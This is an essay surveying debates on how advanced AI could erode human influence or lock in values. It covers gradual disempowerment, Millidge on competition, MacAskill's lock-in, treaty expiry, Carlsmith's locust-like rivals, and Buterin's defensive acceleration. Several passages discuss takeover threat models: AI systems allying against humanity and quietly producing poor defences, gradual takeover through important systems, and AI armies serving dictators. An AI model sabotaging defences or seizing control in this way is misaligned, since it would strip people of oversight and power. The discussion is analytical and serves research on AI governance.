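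A blog reply, Nintil's *slaying alexanders moloch*, argues that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish and that the outcome would change if they were only 95% selfish. The second claim depends on the numbers. Suppose a farmer gives his neighbours' profits a twentieth of the weight he gives his own. Switching off the filter gains him $299 and costs the others $999 in total, which he counts as about $50, so he still switches it off. He would leave it on only if he gave their profits a weight of at least about 30%, though a lower weight would be enough if each farm did more harm.

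### How AI could make people dispensable

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. (Nora Ammann, who distinguishes domination from competitive erosion, is a co-author.) They begin by asking why firms and states serve people as well as they do. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human labour and thought to function. A government can't easily starve the workers who feed its army. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

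In the economy, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more and more jobs.
2. Firms that replace people with AI undercut those that don't. The same applies to managers, since waiting for a human to approve each decision costs time.
3. People earn less from work, so their spending makes up a smaller part of demand.
4. Firms then have less reason to make what people want, and more reason to serve whoever has the money, which may be other automated firms.

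States today rely on people for taxes, staff and a degree of consent. If most revenue comes from AI companies, a government gains much less from a healthy and educated population. Some oil-rich states offer a partial precedent, since a government funded by oil has less need to bargain with taxpayers. Rulers also need soldiers and police to follow orders, and they sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, which automated forces might not do. As AI takes over administration and the drafting of laws, officials lose the ability to obstruct a bad policy, and citizens may no longer understand the rules they live under. People could keep the vote but would no longer be able to back it up with strikes, tax revolts and mutinies.

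Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in one area to spread to others, so voters may be unable to restrain firms through the state, and a hostile public culture may fail to restrain either. Companies can turn money into political influence, a state that depends on them for revenue will hesitate to regulate them, and AI-generated media can shape what the public asks for. None of this requires an AI that disobeys its owner or wants power. A state that kept spending heavily on citizens who added nothing to its strength would also risk falling behind states that didn't.

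The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from not needing people to not serving them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them. If everyone owned shares in AI companies, people could live off capital and keep their purchasing power. But pensioners vote alongside workers who expect to grow old, and those workers still have leverage. Shares are worth something only while a state enforces the owner's rights. So the argument depends on whether laws that people make while they have leverage will still protect them after they lose it.

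*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the lack of opposition in such scenarios. In Jedlička's reading, all the feedback that Kulveit and colleagues describe between the economy, culture and the state makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without a serious fight. But people often respond to what they expect before it happens. Customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, which can make it fail. People who expect AI to leave them powerless might likewise organise against it while they still have power. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, whether or not the AI ever arrives.

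This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable, but a weaker objection to the mechanism. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so resistance would have to come early, perhaps before most people had noticed any harm. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds under different regimes. A country whose citizens slow it down could then fall behind one whose citizens can't, and the slowdown might not last without an agreement between the two countries.

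### An illustration with two blocs

A made-up example shows how small differences add up. Two blocs start out the same size. One puts everything into growth and grows 10% a year. The other diverts a tenth of its growth to human welfare, so it grows 9%. After *t* years, the second bloc's share of the total is:

$$\frac{1.09^t}{1.09^t + 1.10^t}$$

The second bloc's share falls from half at the start to about 29% after 100 years. If AI makes both blocs grow ten times as fast, at 100% and 90% a year, the second bloc still gives up only a tenth of its growth, but its share falls to 29% in about 18 years and to about 0.6% after 100 years. If both blocs pay the same levy for human welfare, they grow at the same rate and their shares stay the same.

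At 9% a year, the second bloc ends the century about 5,500 times as large as it began, so its people might live extremely well. But it loses influence over whatever depends on relative size, such as who would win a war or who can afford to buy land. This leaves it less able to steer the future, and its people could also end up worse off if the larger bloc wanted their land and energy.

The example assumes that growth rates stay constant for a century and that neither bloc attacks the other or copies its technology. It also assumes that spending on people does not increase growth. This is false today, since schools and hospitals make an economy more productive, but it might become true once AI does nearly all the work.

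The example also assumes that the diversion cannot be postponed. A bloc that could grow at 10% for a century before looking after people would still hold half the total at the end of that century. This idea underlies the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any winning strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. Some things people value can wait, such as monuments or the settlement of other planets, but food and a say in decisions being made now cannot. A bloc that waits must also check that its values survive repeated redesigns of its AI, while a rival that doesn't mind what its successors want can skip those checks.

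Equal levies protect the shares only if everyone pays. Suppose a third party starts with 1% of the total and refuses to pay. After a century, it would have about 2.5% at the slower rates, which the others could probably tolerate, but about 63% at the faster rates. An agreement that could survive a few small holdouts in an ordinary economy might therefore fail in one that AI had greatly accelerated.

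### Whether competition can create values

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge disputed the view described so far, that human values are luxuries that competition strips away. Humans are a product of fierce competition and still ended up with kindness and love, so he thinks something must be wrong with a model in which competition destroys all such values.

Millidge starts with plankton, which live in water that is much the same everywhere, depend on the same sunlight and compete extremely hard. The oceans still contain a huge variety of them, though one species should have replaced the rest long ago if competition always led to a single winner. He explains this by *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. When one species becomes very common, others gain more by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks and rarer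 species with different strengths recover. He compares this to coalition politics, in which weaker parties band together against whoever is about to take over. An AI could be more powerful than any other single AI and still be much weaker than all the others combined.

The rest of his case concerns trust. A group that cooperates can usually beat the same number of individuals who fight one another, but only if it can deal with members who cheat. Millidge thinks many human values developed because they helped groups do this. People can't work out whether each possible theft would benefit them, so they learn a general rule against stealing and pass it on to their children. Over generations, such rules turn into ideas like honour and duty. He explains liberalism in a similar way, arguing that it let people with different beliefs work together and that liberal societies outcompeted most others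 in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. AI systems that face the same problems might arrive at similar answers. He also doubts that relief from competition would help much, because values under no pressure tend to drift in strange directions.

Plankton are good evidence that hard competition need not make everything the same. But we can learn little from them about whether anything worthwhile survives, since, as Millidge accepts, plankton presumably have no values to lose. The biological check may also be weaker for AI, because an AI might be able to redesign itself when a new enemy appears, which a species can't do. One critic adds that an AI with more chips can run more copies of itself, which can then try to get still more chips.

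The same critic distinguishes cooperating for one's own benefit from caring about others. Some agents cooperate after careful calculation and some out of habit, but both will stop once they notice that it no longer benefits them. Habits are easy to change, as when someone who has used one kind of appointment calendar for five years switches after hearing of a better one. A real friend, though, values the other person and doesn't abandon them when the benefits end. In humans, caring is innate and leads to cooperation. An AI that was good enough at strategy could get the benefits of cooperation without caring about anyone, by working out when to keep its promises.

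Millidge's account allows for this possibility. If people adopt moral rules because calculating every case is too hard, an AI that found the calculation easy might never need the rules. He grants that such AIs might form something recognisable as a civilisation yet have no values in the moral philosophers' sense. He also mentions that AIs might merge instead of trading, which would undermine most of the game theory behind his argument.

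Other critics doubt that cooperation among AIs would include humans, even if it were sincere. Trust is useful between parties that can help or hurt each other, and people might be unable to do either to AIs. Companies already make agreements and protect their reputations, but one critic says a world containing only companies would be dead. Another points to how humans have treated animals, even though they cooperate quite well with others of similar power. Competition might well produce trust among AIs, as Millidge expects, but they would need another reason to extend it to us.

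Millidge has some preliminary ideas about where that reason could come from. One is to give as many AIs as possible overlapping values that are decent for humans, so that most of them would have an incentive to unite against a dangerous exception. Developers would have to succeed at alignment fairly often, though not every time, and the shared values would have to survive the competition that follows. Another idea is to connect human brains directly to AI systems so that people could take part in the AIs' society. A faster connection would remove one handicap people have in dealing with AI, but it would make them useful partners only if their brains could still contribute something the AIs lacked. Otherwise, they would be the unnecessary appendage that plex described to Tang.

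## Why AI may instead let a few people fix the future

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) thinks the competition now deciding the future could end within our lifetimes, and that whoever held power then could steer events more reliably than any ruler in history. He compares history to a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles into one slot.

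MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove most of the obstacles that defeated past rulers' efforts to fix the future. Those rulers died, could not choose what their successors would value, and had no institutions that would reliably serve their goals afterwards. Inventions, revolts and foreign armies also disrupted their plans. One of MacAskill's examples is the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe, but the Church could not prevent the Reformation less than two centuries later.

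He draws on *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say that a feature of society locks in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. Society can still change afterwards. If the United States rather than China came to dominate the world, its government might later change beyond recognition, but that early victory could still have ruled out many futures. Lock-in can also happen because a ruler who could give up power never wants to.

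### Copying values exactly

Suppose a government wanted to fix a constitution forever. It could train an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can do) to enforce it, and give the AGI control of the police and army. The government could store copies of the AGI in many places and occasionally reload the original to check that the working versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this check to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

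Robin Hanson, reviewing an earlier book of MacAskill's in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), doubts that immortality would keep values stable. He notes that firms and cities can outlive all their members, yet their values change a great deal, and that software rots although it could in principle last forever. Firms are a weak comparison, because nobody can reload the original version of a firm. Software is a better one, because an old, unchanged program often stops working when everything around it has changed. A perfectly preserved enforcer would likewise meet cases its makers never imagined, such as whether a person who copies their mind gets a second vote, and might decide them in ways its makers would have hated.

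Copying also preserves mistakes, including any error in the original alignment. The original model would also have to judge successors far more capable than itself, as Rost's human overseers would. A regime could avoid this by never upgrading. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a regime that saves a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. That would deal with plex's worry about traits getting lost between generations, but the regime would fall behind any rival that kept improving its AI. Exact copying is therefore most likely to last where there are no serious rivals.

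### Loyal machines and lasting rulers

An automated army and civil service would free a dictator from relying on people who might desert, and could also make it easier to seize power. An insider might hide instructions in the military's software, or a company with the best technology might build its own army.

For such a regime to last, its machines must obey the ruler and nobody else, which is also its weak point. Someone would have to win over many people to turn a human army, but could take control of an army that obeys every properly authorised order by stealing the authorisation. Automation would therefore protect a dictator much better from crowds than from the engineers who maintain the system.

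The ruler must also avoid dying, or find a successor with the same values. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. MacAskill suggests that such a regime could persist indefinitely if outsiders left it alone. But the copies would also have to cooperate. They may do so if each wants communism, but if each wants to be the one in charge, they will be rivals for power.

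Citizens might threaten a dictator less than one would expect. MacAskill thinks most beings created after AGI will probably be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then do without secret police, because the population would sincerely support the regime. Even without a dictator, each generation could make sure the next one shared its moral views, which would end the generational change in views that may have driven much of our moral progress.

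The ruler might still have a change of heart. MacAskill allows for this but thinks dictators are unlikely to reflect much, since nobody can make them listen to opposing arguments. He also expects people to become able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, so a zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt.

### Commitments that nobody can undo

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider treaties between two countries with automated armies. Each country could build its forces to obey the treaty and let the other verify this, or both could hand enforcement to a third-party AI. The agreement might then continue even if both sides came to regret it.

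This would differ greatly from current law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, quoted in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), allows the parties to end a treaty at any time if they all consent. An AI that enforced the original text against everyone would remove that option.

For the commitment to hold, each side would need to understand the other's AI well enough to predict what it would do, and be sure of having inspected all of it. A single hidden drone factory could undo the arrangement, as could an outsider who grew stronger than all the signatories combined.

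### A winner without rivals

All these mechanisms are safer for their owners if nobody outside can challenge them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could happen if the major powers agreed on a world government to manage very rapid change, or if one country or coalition outgrew everyone else.

A country could outgrow the others even if all of them were on the same growth path. Suppose economies grow as $e^{t^2}$, so that growth keeps speeding up, and country A is one unit of time ahead of country B. A's size relative to B's is then:

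$$\frac{e^{(t+1)^2}}{e^{t^2}} = e^{2t+1}$$

A is about 20 times as large as B at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2. With exponential growth, a head start of the same length would keep A ahead by a constant factor.

The gap widens only while growth keeps accelerating and B cannot copy A's technology. If both eventually reached the same physical limits, B could catch up, unless A had meanwhile taken something B could not get back, perhaps territory in space. MacAskill thinks star systems are probably easier to defend than to attack, because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances, probably in plain view, and a dust cloud could destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. If so, the first settlers might keep their territory indefinitely.

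That could happen with a thousand independent owners as easily as with one. A strong defensive advantage would protect communities from their rivals, as Assadi hopes, but it would also tend to preserve the shares they held when it arrived. Ideas could still spread between communities.

Hanson thinks MacAskill's takeover scenario relies on one AI suddenly pulling far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill's 2025 argument requires only a small lead, because accelerating growth could turn it into a decisive advantage (one large enough to overpower all rivals permanently). Hanson also points out that even a power that ruled Earth's whole civilisation would probably face alien competitors in about a billion years. This is a fair objection to the word "forever", but a billion years is still long enough for the concern to matter.

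### How a short reign could become a long one

A regime doesn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure itself for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

How long such a regime lasts depends on how quickly it gets safer. Suppose it goes through a series of stages, each twice as long as the one before, and has a 10% chance of falling in each. It has about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which together last more than 10,000 years, but it will certainly fall eventually. If the risk instead halves with every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. More generally, MacAskill says that a regime can have a chance of lasting forever only if its risk per year falls fast enough for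 the total risk over all time to stay finite.

Nobody knows whether real risks would fall like this. Better forecasting would help a regime avoid blunders, and once scientists had discovered nearly everything, no invention would be left to upset it. But its members might still quarrel, or it might have a flaw that nobody had noticed. Holden Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists it among the weakest points of his case for this century's importance and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

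### How steering can get both harder and easier

plex and Assadi fear that humanity will lose the ability to steer, while MacAskill expects some people to get much better at it. These views are compatible if humanity's joint control shrinks while one faction's control grows, and a single change could cause both. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe frees a government from needing its people, so it could prepare the way for a dictator, even if nobody intended it.

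The main disagreement is over whether competition ever ends. If it never does, a regime that refuses to change its values will eventually lose to one that adapts. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how competition ends. Assadi's three safeguards against an evolutionary future (a world government, very strong coordination and a large defensive advantage) are almost the same as MacAskill's list of what could shield a regime or a settlement from outside disruption. Someone who gives each safeguard a 50% chance of appearing if the earlier ones fail should put 87.5% on at least one appearing. Any of them might also fix the future in place.

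Lock-in could also follow erosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a race may reward the countries most willing to cut corners on safety and ethics. If one country won, it could then make permanent the values that had helped it win. Hanson describes a version without a winner, in which competition selects the fittest values and they stop changing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether good values can survive competition with values that favour growth for its own sake, and one reader replied that much depends on how easy space is to defend.

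### The dilemma for coordination

An agreement that can stop competition has to bind parties who want to leave. But an enforcer may be unable to tell whether a party wants to reform the agreement or cheat on it. A government that breaks a treaty because its citizens now think the terms unjust takes much the same steps as one that breaks it to gain an advantage, so an enforcer strong enough to stop cheating will also stop reform.

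Allowing changes by unanimous consent helps when everyone has come to regret a treaty, but not when one party benefits from the old terms or when the only parties who can consent are governments that no longer answer to anybody.

MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which society may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He would like humanity to reflect at length on its values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replied that any central power able to organise this reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could fix values too, and probably faster than competition would. He complained in 2022 that MacAskill had not considered this danger. MacAskill's more recent proposals at least partly address it.

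### Who would enforce an expiry date?

*How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that publishes much of MacAskill's work, proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people reauthorise them, for example after 20 years. The expiry date could also depend on the amount of computation done, which makes sense if AI speeds everything up. If a century of progress took a decade, a five-year arrangement would last through about fifty years' worth of progress.

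MacAskill cites as a precedent Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later. But an Intelsat member that disliked the permanent terms risked only its part in a satellite network, whereas a country that had given up its own AI programme might have no alternative.

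MacAskill faces this problem in his own draft treaty, part of Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). An American-led coalition would build AGI under an interim arrangement. A definitive arrangement would replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Leaders of all nine founding members could use kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The members would also split the encrypted model, so that at least six would have to agree to unlock it.

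These powers are physical, which makes them better than a promise, but they would be strongest early on. Once the project had produced robots, weapons and great wealth, switching off the data centres might no longer be enough to stop whoever held these assets, and members that had come to depend on the project's AI would hesitate to shut it down. MacAskill supports expiry dates by quoting Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that enforcing a law beyond its natural term would be "an act of force and not of right". But a government with a loyal automated army could rule by force alone.

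Expiry works differently for a ban on large AI training runs, because nobody has to enforce the expiry. Once the ban lapses, developers can start training. The danger is that they all start at once. Finke notes that companies confident of the end date could spend the preceding years preparing for it, and that everyone who wanted the ban lifted would know when to lobby. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed sets out conditions for ending the treaty altogether. He recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify the conditions for relaxing the limits. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

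An expiry date therefore works better for a restraint than for a governing body, though a restraint that ends abruptly could restart the race. For a governing body, it matters more that someone else keeps enough power to remove it.

### Delaying space and preventing autocracy

MacAskill would also postpone decisions about who owns space. A treaty could require international approval for travel beyond the solar system, or begin to apply once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments may accept such terms fairly easily while the matter seems remote, but enforcing them is harder. According to a 2026 podcast from Forethought, SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The United States would then be best placed to enforce the delay, but would also have the most to gain from breaking it. A probe already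 travelling at close to the speed of light would be hard to recall, so other countries would need to act before launch.

The measures against autocracy look more promising, because people can take them while they still have leverage. MacAskill suggests training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it. He would also try to stop any single country from dominating, since even a democracy might turn autocratic once it no longer needed its citizens' work. Some of his other suggestions are riskier. For example, speeding up AI development in democracies might keep autocracies from winning but would intensify the race.

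Keeping options open can mean missing some deals. Fin Moorhouse, posting as finm (2026), points out in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* that some deals are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes, but not afterwards. Similarly, two countries that don't know which of them will reach superintelligence first could promise to share power and wealth whoever wins. They would have to make that promise early, and it would have to outlast the race, because if it expired soon after AGI arrived, the winner could wait it out.

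## Which conflicts an agreement can end and which it cannot

Two countries racing to superintelligence can both gain from a promise to share, but in some conflicts no deal would benefit both sides. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith separates two ways competition could ruin the future. In *negative-sum competition*, everybody ends up worse off than they would under some available agreement, so everybody has a reason to want one. In a conflict of values, one side does well out of the competition because of what it wants, so it has no reason to stop. He thinks Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't distinguish these clearly enough. The fish farmers in that essay would all gain by agreeing to use filters, but a farmer who liked dirty water would gain nothing from the agreement.

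### An arms race

In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), the technology researcher Eric Drexler gives rough payoffs for an AI arms race between two great powers. Each power can settle for defence or try to dominate. If both try to dominate, he puts the result at plus or minus 100, with a question mark. The table treats this as a coin toss, worth 0 on average. Each cell lists power A's payoff first.

| | B settles for defence | B tries to dominate |
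|---|---|---|
| **A settles for defence** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A tries to dominate** | 100, −100 | 0, 0 |

A does better by trying to dominate, whatever B does. A gets 100 instead of 95 if B settles for defence, and an average of 0 instead of −100 if B also tries to dominate. B is in the same position, so both try to dominate and average 0, although each would get 95 if both settled for defence.

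A credible promise solves this without either side having to change what it wants. If A is certain that B will comply with a treaty, a penalty of just over 5 for breaking it is enough to make A comply. If A thinks B is only 90% likely to comply, the penalty has to be about 15, and if A is sure that B will cheat, it has to be over 100. Inspections can therefore replace much of the penalty, because a side that trusts its rival needs less deterrence.

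Carlsmith is optimistic about many conflicts of this kind, because nobody wants the bad outcome and better technology may make promises more credible. Drexler thinks the main obstacle is that states don't believe a stable defence is possible, so they never seriously consider the top left cell. He thinks a state that does see the possibility should press its rival towards a deal, mainly by warning it of the dangers the race poses to both.

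### A rival that wants to consume

Carlsmith's hardest case is an actor with *locust-like values*, who wants to grow and consume resources for the sake of growth and consumption themselves. Such an actor might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with a pointless goal, would rather not waste the galaxy, because it wants the resources to make paperclips.

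In a made-up example, a society that wants to live on its resources competes with locusts for 100 units of territory. Each side can expand carefully or burn resources to go faster. If they move at the same speed, each gets 50 units, but a side that burns resources while the other expands carefully gets 70. If the society burns resources, it loses a fifth of whatever it captures. The society's payoff is what it has left to live on, and the locusts' payoff is what they burn. The society's payoff is listed first.

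| | Locusts hold back | Locusts burn |
|---|---|---|
| **Society holds back** | 50, 0 | 30, 70 |
| **Society burns** | 56, 0 | 40, 50 |

Both sides burn, which leaves the society with 40 and the locusts with 50. If the rival were a paperclip maximiser, which also wants something left over, each side would get 40 by racing and 50 by holding back, so each would gain 10 units from a promise to hold back. Locusts gain nothing from holding back. They would refuse to promise it even under perfect enforcement, because every outcome that is better for the society is worse for them.

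Carlsmith is right that one can't coordinate with locusts to prevent the burning, but the two sides might still agree on a border. In the example, both would do better than by racing if they divided the territory in advance and gave the locusts between 50 and 60 units. But the locusts would burn everything on their side and then want the rest. They might also like the race itself. Carlsmith imagines locusts that love building weapons, and Drexler's warnings about an arms race would have no effect on these locusts.

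Carlsmith admits that this is a bit of a cheat, since he chose a rival that wants exactly what everyone else hopes to avoid. But real actors can be partly like this. Drexler notes that his payoffs reflect material welfare and may undervalue the joy of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred land. If one side valued victory at more than 290 instead of 100, it would prefer an arms race with even odds of winning to the treaty's certain 95. Carlsmith also suspects that competition rewards actors who pursue growth as a means and then come to value it as an end, so such actors may become more common over time.

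### The strategy-stealing assumption

Conflicts of values would be less worrying if the strategy-stealing assumption were true. As the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano states it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence over the long-run future, an equally large group of humans could do something similar and gain about as much. He means flexible influence, which people can decide how to use later. This matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

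Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could copy what the AI does. By symmetry, humans should end up with about 99% of the influence. This is called a strategy-stealing argument, after a mathematical proof that the second player in certain games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead.

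This doesn't require humans to be as capable as AI. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but according to the parents' values. He is confident that human labour will not be competitive with advanced AI in the long run, but human values could be if equally advanced AI worked on their behalf.

Wei Dai, replying to paulfchristiano, objects to treating the strategy-stealing assumption as a default. People make mistakes about what they want and how to get it, and an AI that defers to a mistaken user will do worse than a rival with no user to defer to. Dai would prefer to call strategy-stealing a goal or a framework, since people would have to work to make the assumption true.

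### Which advantages could a deal remove?

Carlsmith lists several ways the assumption could fail even if people could align AI perfectly. Locusts are one of them. In most of the others, the rival uses its advantage as a means to something else, and might give up the advantage if offered enough in return.

A side that refuses to lie, cheat or steal may lose to a rival that is willing to. The rival probably doesn't value lying for its own sake, so it could agree to stop. The honest side can't offer to stop lying in return, because it was never going to lie, so it has to offer something else, such as trade or territory. If lying gains the rival 10 and harms the honest side by 15, a concession worth 12 to each side leaves both better off. The honest side would still have to check that the rival was keeping its promise, because the rival has been willing to lie.

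Some strategies do harm directly. Carlsmith worries that the most competitive way to run a society might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, and he doesn't think the success of liberal societies over the past century rules this out. A rival that used suffering minds as workers because they were cheap might accept payment to use happier ones. But paying also rewards anyone who threatens to create more suffering.

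A ban on attacks could suit two sides that can each hurt the other. If only one side is vulnerable, the deal will look more like a ransom. Good agents may be more vulnerable because they have frail humans to protect. An AI that doesn't need food or clean air could threaten to release a plague, and humans couldn't make the same threat back, though they might be able to threaten the complicated infrastructure that AI depends on. Christiano imagines 1% of agents threatening to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% can't make the same threat, because they want the world to survive.

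A side that is indifferent to value drift is harder to buy off. It doesn't care what its successors want, so it saves itself the work of checking them. Others could pay it to check anyway, but the treaty would also have to outlast its signatories, and this side has done nothing to ensure that its successors will keep its promises. Someone else would need to be able to enforce the treaty against those successors.

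Unequal powers of persuasion could disrupt the bargaining, and they favour whichever values are easiest to spread. Parties with equally persuasive AI might agree to limit its use, as they might limit weapons. But a movement whose simple creed wins converts easily would lose by accepting such limits, and it might win over some of the people negotiating with it.

An agreement has the best chance of ending conflicts caused by haste. Carlsmith describes agents that gain an advantage by not stopping to think, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. Someone who would regret a rushed decision already has a reason to accept a pause, so better information might be enough to persuade them, provided it arrives in time. One reader of the talk adds that a race to launch space probes could put people who want to reflect at a disadvantage and make it harder to get safeguards in place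 everywhere.

During questions, an audience member suggested a deal that would allow any values except locust-like ones. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values turned out to be dangerous. The parties to such a deal would coordinate with each other in the ordinary way, but they would have to use force against the locusts.

### How much a hold-out matters

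The force they would need depends on whether attack is cheaper than defence. Suppose a coalition spends a fraction *d* of its resources on defence, a hold-out spends everything it has on attack, and each unit of attack takes *k* units of defence to stop. If the hold-out has a share *h* of the world's resources, the coalition is safe as long as *d*(1 − *h*) is at least *kh*, which means:

$$h \le \frac{d}{d+k}$$

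A coalition that spends a tenth of its resources on defence can tolerate a hold-out with half the world's resources if defending against an attack takes a tenth of the resources the attack does. If defence and attack take equal resources, the coalition can tolerate a hold-out with about 9% of the world's resources. If defence takes ten times as much as attack, that falls to only about 1%. So a treaty that leaves out a few small countries might work well if defence takes much less than attack, but be useless if it takes much more.

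The formula assumes that an attacker with little money can do only a little damage, which may not stay true. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably discover some eventually under existing institutions, and that superintelligence would speed this up. The danger depends partly on existing defences, because a pathogen that would devastate one population might do nothing to an immune one. But he allows that some recipes could be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. The only protection then might be to suppress the research that leads to them, and one careless laboratory could be as dangerous as a hostile superpower.

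Space may favour defenders. One reader of Carlsmith's talk guesses there is about an 80% chance that defence will have the advantage there, and so estimates that leaving locusts completely alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Like MacAskill, the reader bases this on the great distances involved, but accepts that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets. Carlsmith is less sure, though he often hears people say they are confident that defence will have the advantage.

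The 20% figure also leaves out any space that locusts would settle before anyone else. If they took a quarter of space by moving faster than others, the expected loss would be 40%, the original 20% plus a quarter of the remaining 80%. The same reader thinks serious precautions are worth taking while the balance remains uncertain.

Strong defences also protect abusive regimes. A comment on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* argues that even a defence-dominant universe might need powerful government across star systems, because otherwise nobody could win a just war against a distant regime that was causing terrible suffering.

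### Shifting the balance on purpose

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to deliberately make defence easier. He first set out the idea in an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls his programme "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and choosing ones that don't give a central authority more power. He thinks these aims support each other because decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a period of war and then rule by the strongest.

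Buterin compares this with programmes that leave out one of its parts. Spreading powerful technology without favouring defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone stepping in as a protector and staying permanently. Central control fails when the centre is the source of danger or error. His examples include the World Health Organization, which he says took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. Slowing technology can work for a time, as it has with nuclear weapons, but whoever cheats most eventually gets ahead.

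He illustrates the programme with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers warn people when the virus is present. Only about 60% of people follow the advice to wear a mask after a warning and stay at home if infected, but this is enough to end the outbreak. Filtering would have to slow the spread considerably for this to work, because even if the 60% never infected anyone, each patient would have to infect fewer than 2.5 people on average without masks or isolation. Good defences therefore reduce the number of people who have to cooperate.

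In reply to a scenario in which superintelligent AI takes over, Buterin recommends more secure computers, protection from engineered diseases, and tools that make people harder to mislead. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* objects that AI would be developing these defences too. If the most capable AI systems were all allied against humanity, they could produce poor defences or none at all. His plan therefore works only if some of those systems would not join such an alliance.

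A related post, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, considers a gradual takeover, in which AI spreads through important systems before striking, and a sudden attack on existing weaknesses. It proposes defences against both, but people discussing it did not agree on whether defence would win.

The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that if superintelligence is only a few years away, people may not be able to build all these defences first. He would begin by making people legally liable for the harm AI does, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and misuses. Owners would then have a reason to secure their systems, whether or not they had joined any agreement.

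If liability were not enough, Buterin would prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies all signed an approval each week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could exempt a favoured army. His programme is meant to be decentralised, but it might need this central off switch. He prefers this approach to an American attempt to win the AI race and then dictate terms to China. He sees both liability and the chip controls as stopgaps, since what needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years.

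### Weapons that can only defend

Drexler's proposal offers some hope even where attacking takes few resources. He builds on a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that how much states fear each other's weapons depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler thinks advanced AI could help with both. It could design and build huge numbers of weapons that can only defend, and rivals could verify that the weapons are defensive without learning each other's legitimate secrets.

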